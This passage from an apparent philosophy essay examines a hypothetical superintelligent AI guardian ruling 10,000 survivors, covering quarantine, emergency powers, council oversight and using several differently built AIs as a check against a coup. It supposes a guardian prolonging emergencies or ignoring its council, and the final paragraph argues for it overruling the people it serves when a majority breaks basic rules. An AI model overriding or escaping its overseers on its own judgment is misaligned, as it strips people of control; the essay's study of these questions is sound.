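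Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something has the power to interfere when interference is right. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose more than they gained if parents had no power to dominate them. Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

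Luck's example is convincing, but it justifies much less than the guardian proposes. The AI in his story prevents people from killing others, which a bystander would also be permitted to do, but assigning donors would not prevent any crime. The comparison with God also works only if the ruler is perfectly good, which the 10,000 could not check. Luck himself is not confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

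Sparrow's argument is mainly a reason not to build superintelligent AI, so it offers little to people who already live under one. But it implies that better treatment alone would not free them. To do that, the guardian would have to give them powers it could not easily take back.

### Emergencies, quarantine and consent

It is easiest to excuse a guardian for acting without consent when there is no time to ask. If the number of people carrying a disease doubled every two days, 50 carriers would become 1,600 in ten days. A guardian that waited ten days for a vote might no longer be able to contain the outbreak, and many of those who died would have wanted it to act.

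Most defenders of rights accept quarantine, even though it confines people who have done nothing wrong. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill, and the city confined her in 1907. It released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking, but she went back to it under another name and infected more people. From 1915 the city kept her on an island until she died in 1938. Her case is good evidence for isolating carriers and also for treating them better, since she had earned her living as a cook and would have needed other work that paid as well. A guardian powerful enough to rule the world could house 50 people comfortably and look for a cure, so it would have almost no excuse for killing them.

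The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights draws a similar line. It lets states suspend some rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and never the right not to be arbitrarily killed. A guardian could follow the same rule and give up its emergency powers after a fixed time unless the people renewed them. Without that time limit, it could prolong an emergency indefinitely, because it would decide whether the danger had passed.

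For slower problems, such as the food supply, the guardian could let people decide. Ten thousand people, about the population of a small town, could elect a council and vote directly on a cap. The guardian would forecast harvests and carry out the decision. Sparrow, who draws this arrangement from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sees some merit in it but objects that an AI with the power to ignore the council would still be in control.

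The objection may be too broad, since it would also apply to national armies. Most armies could overthrow their governments, yet people in stable democracies do not usually think of themselves as the army's subjects. They rely on many officers and soldiers refusing to join a coup. The remnant could have a similar safeguard if several AIs, built in different ways, each controlled part of its food, power and defences and answered to the council. Copies of a single AI would not provide this safeguard, since an argument that persuaded one to disobey would probably persuade them all.

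The council would also need its own way to check the guardian's forecasts, and the guardian would have to accept a refusal even when it thought the people were wrong. Under those conditions, a cap on births or a quarantine could be as legitimate as many existing laws. Donors could be available to anyone who wanted them.

However, the 9,700 people without edited genes could vote to expel the other 300, or the healthy could vote to kill the carriers, and neither vote would mean the victims had consented. The people would need some rules that no majority could set aside. If a majority broke those rules, the guardian would have a good reason to overrule the people it served, much as the AI does in Luck's second future. Human courts already overrule majorities to protect individuals, but they depend on other people to carry out their judgments.
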